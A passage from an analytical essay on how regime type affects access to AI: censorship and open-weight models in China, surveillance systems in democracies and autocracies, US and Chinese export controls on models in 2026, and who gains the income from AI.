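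Open-weight models are harder to supervise because their makers lose control of them once people download them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that they would help dissidents enough to alarm the Communist Party. Anyone who goes online in China passes several identity checks, so the authorities could probably trace a person who tried to reach a large audience. Chinese companies also build some political limits into the models.

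The best open-weight models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, fill about 2,800 gigabytes of memory, as much as 175 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Webster estimates that running the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. A student in Shanghai or Lagos can run a small open-weight model at home, but will have access to the best ones only through a company that a government can regulate.

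If Milner's argument applies to AI, autocracies should have fewer AI users than democracies of similar income, with the heaviest censors furthest behind. Rød and Weidmann's findings on the internet suggest instead that censors will promote the technology and choose its suppliers. China's record with AI fits the second pattern. The government's fear of the technology's political effects has affected which AI people can use much more than whether they use it.

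### AI as a tool of control

Rød and Weidmann thought governments that censor the internet expanded it partly because it helped them watch people. AI strengthens this motive, since software can sort through records that no police force would have time to read. Elected governments also run such systems. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six of them from first idea to current use, mostly through public documents and investigative reporting. They expected that the features that make control easier would differ between regimes.

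| System | Use | Regime (V-Dem class in the study) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | Licence-plate cameras, United States | Liberal democracy | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | Police searches for suspects, Britain | Electoral democracy | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Detecting welfare fraud, Amsterdam | Liberal democracy | Withdrawn by the city |
| Lavender | Identifying military targets, Israel in Gaza | Electoral democracy | Reportedly out of use, unconfirmed |
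| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Policing, Xinjiang in China | Closed autocracy | Expanding |
| Sfera | Face recognition for fares, Moscow metro | Electoral autocracy | Expanding |

Similar features have been found in surveillance and targeting systems under every kind of regime. Several systems combine records from agencies outside policing. Others have safeguards that users can ignore. American police officers must give a reason when they search Flock's data, but many reasons are too vague to audit. Israel's military said that analysts check whether each target meets its legal criteria, while investigative reports described checks of about 20 seconds to confirm that the target was male. Moscow presented Sfera as a convenient way to pay, and by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests.

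Sania and colleagues chose systems that could serve as instruments of control, so their comparison cannot show how common such systems are under each regime. They also left the study of features that prevent abuse for later work. The harm was far greater in Xinjiang, where the platform supported the mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, than in Amsterdam, where the software wrongly flagged some welfare applications during tests. Regime type may affect how a state uses such a system much more than whether it buys one.

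Surveillance also makes it harder to treat access as a benefit, because a ruler who can read what people ask a domestic chatbot has a reason to want everybody to use it. High use in an autocracy could therefore reflect generosity, surveillance or both, and ranking countries by their share of users would not show which.

### Command by a capable state

China brought electricity to its villages early because it had local organisation, officials who could carry out a plan, and a task they could measure. These advantages carry over only partly to AI. A government can build data centres and order schools and offices to use AI, but it cannot make a chatbot useful to a farmer by ordering its use.

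If a state spreads AI by command, use would first rise rapidly at work and in public services, before any rise at home. Official figures would also exceed independent ones, as they did for Chinese villages when compared with satellite data. China's 2027 target for AI agents and devices will be an early case. China's official count of AI users is already far above Microsoft's, though Microsoft probably misses many users.

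A capable state can also hold AI back. Washington approved limited sales to China of the H200, an American AI chip. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing then discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, even though it outperformed the domestic alternatives, to push them towards Chinese suppliers. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups already struggle to serve their users and train new models with the chips they have. The decision may prove worthwhile in ten years, but meanwhile it leaves less computing power for answering people's questions.

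### A press that exposes failure

Sen's argument about famine applies to severe failures that the national government might otherwise miss. Lack of access to AI is not yet that kind of failure, because people don't die from it and reporters seldom travel to a village to write about it.

The press can report more easily on a government's AI system when it harms people, and there is some sign that openness helps in these cases. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, officials formally dismantled only Amsterdam's. The city tested it for bias before full use and found that it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities more often. It also performed worse than the process it was meant to replace, and officials cited that result when they ended it. The tests contributed more to this outcome than newspapers did. Outside evaluators also examined Britain's facial recognition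 vans, but the police have kept expanding their use. Sania and colleagues found little public information about any testing of Flock's cameras or Lavender.

Systems in democracies are not always better documented. Investigators have published more technical detail about Xinjiang's platform than about the one built by Flock, a private American company. But Sania and colleagues found less information about oversight and safeguards for the Chinese, Russian and Israeli military systems than for the others.

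If the mechanism carried over fully, democracies would withdraw harmful AI systems sooner and lose more users after a scandal, just as fewer children were vaccinated in Britain and Sweden after the whooping cough vaccine scare. The low trust in AI that Kiss and Rosa-García found in democracies could be an early sign of this, but the Dutch are sceptical of AI and still among its heaviest users in the world.

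### Supply across borders

Few countries make the best models, so most governments can only decide whether to allow AI from foreign companies. Countries waiting for COVID-19 vaccines were in this position in 2021, and countries that relied on American AI entered it in June 2026.

On 12 June the American government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser call it the first American export control on an AI model, rather than on the chips used to train one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and disputes that this justified the order. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff.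 Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government let a select group of large American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, then lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. The European Union had received an offer of access to Mythos in early June and lost it within days. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

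According to the theory of winning coalitions, an elected government has little reason to protect foreigners' access, and the American government did not protect it. But the comparison with vaccines is imperfect, because a dose can be given to only one person, while a model can serve people in many countries at once if there is enough computing power. India also stopped vaccine exports so that its own voters could have the doses, whereas the American order took the models away from Americans as well as foreigners.

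It is unclear how often this could happen again. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's "voluntary" framework for reviewing new models has become a licensing system in practice. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government has not published the framework, and that outsiders cannot tell whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

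Chinese companies, meanwhile, had been giving models away. The US government's US–China Economic and Security Review Commission warns in *Two Loops* (2026) that American companies risk losing the global race for users. Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly one billion downloads, according to a figure cited by Chatham House, though one developer or automated system can account for thousands. Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think both build on Qwen. The day after the American order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this as a response to the ban, but a model takes months to prepare, so the ban can have influenced at most the timing and the advertising.

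China also has self-interested reasons to release open-weight models. Webster lists goodwill abroad, customers for Chinese cloud services, and the chance to undercut expensive American rivals. Companies short of chips also benefit when other people run their models for them. Open weights resemble China's 2021 vaccine exports in that both required little sacrifice from China. The French company Mistral and several American companies also publish open weights, so the practice is not limited to autocracies.

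By the autumn Beijing was also tightening control. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits. On 16 October two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export control list. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The list includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

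Under the draft, foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but the controls would apply to companies that transferred the underlying technology or installed it on servers abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports this distinction, citing an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It also reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release their models openly and license them overseas.

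A country that depends on foreign AI can lose an online service overnight if the supplier cuts it off, as Anthropic had to do. But nobody can recall a model that a university in Ghana has already downloaded, although it will gradually fall behind newer ones. The American order and the Chinese draft both apply first to the most capable models, so poorer countries will most likely keep access to good AI but get the best AI late or with conditions attached.

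For some weeks in June, the United States restricted access to its AI models while China shared its own. By October, both governments claimed the power to decide model by model what to share. If regime type determined what countries share, the difference should have lasted. Rivalry explains their behavior at least as well, since the leading country has technology to protect and its challenger needs to win customers.

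### Access to AI and income from AI

A light bulb or a vaccine directly benefits the person who gets it, so counting who has one is a reasonable way to measure who benefits. With AI, much of the gain may reach people through wages, profits and taxes. In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers receive 60 and owners receive 40. AI raises output to 110, but companies need less labour, so workers receive 58 and owners 52. Every worker could have a free chatbot and still be poorer. A 25 per cent tax on the owners' extra 12 would raise 3, and if the government paid that to workers, they would have 61, slightly more than the 60 they received before AI.

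The labour share, the part of income that goes to wages, salaries and benefits, was falling long before chatbots appeared. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) estimated that it fell by about 5 percentage points of corporate income worldwide between the 1970s and 2012. They attributed about half of the fall to cheaper equipment, including computers, which led firms to replace workers. This makes any effect of AI hard to isolate, because the share might have kept falling without it.

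Early evidence on AI itself showed small effects on pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Through 2024 they found no significant change in either, and ruled out average effects of more than 1 per cent. Workers who used AI reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but only a small fraction of that gain appeared in their pay. If that held as the savings grew, most of the benefit would go to employers or customers. But these data come from before AI could complete long tasks unaided, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

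AI has advanced furthest in software, where employment has grown. Microsoft reports that the number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5 per cent in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, and in March 2026 was about 4 per cent higher than a year earlier. Cheaper software may have created more demand for it. However, the labour share of income can fall even while employment rises, if profits grow faster than total pay.

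Regime type might matter more for income than for access. In *Democracies Pay Higher Wages*, Rodrik (1999) found that manufacturing workers earned more in democracies than in autocracies with similar productivity and income, and estimated that Mexican wages would rise by 10 to 40 per cent if Mexico became as democratic as the United States. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2015) found that democratisation raised tax revenue as a share of national income by about 16 per cent in the long run, but had no reliable effect on inequality. Elected governments seem to collect more tax without necessarily transferring it to the poor, which is similar to Ross's finding on health spending.

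Neither study covers what happens when a technology reduces the need for labour. Workers in a democracy gain higher wages partly because they are free to organise and strike, and a strike is less effective if software can do the work. They would still have their votes, so taxes might become more important than wage bargaining for spreading the benefits.

So far there are few policies for sharing the gains from AI to compare. Graylin and Rosenwasser contrast those in the United States, the European Union and China. For the United States they list only proposals, including a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to put half of each leading AI company into a public fund. They count European welfare states as redistribution already in force, though these existed long before AI. They also count China's "golden shares", which are small state holdings in leading companies. These holdings are typically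 about 1 per cent of a company and give the state a say in its decisions, so they increase state control more than citizens' incomes.

Most countries face a further difficulty because the AI companies' profits arise elsewhere. A government in Ghana or Bolivia can tax the local firms and workers that AI makes more productive, but the subscription fees go abroad, mostly to the United States. Even if a large majority of voters supported redistribution, the government could have little to redistribute. Open-weight models would help, since a local company that could afford the hardware could run one and keep more of the income at home.

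The source of a government's revenue may also matter. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's extended theory, rulers who live on oil revenue depend less on a productive population than rulers who tax their people. If a few AI companies supplied most of a state's revenue, its ruler might similarly be able to neglect people whose work had lost its value. This is a conjecture, and Saudi Arabia's cheap household electricity shows that a ruler with oil revenue may still choose to share it. The share of a government's tax revenue that comes from wages would be the figure to watch.
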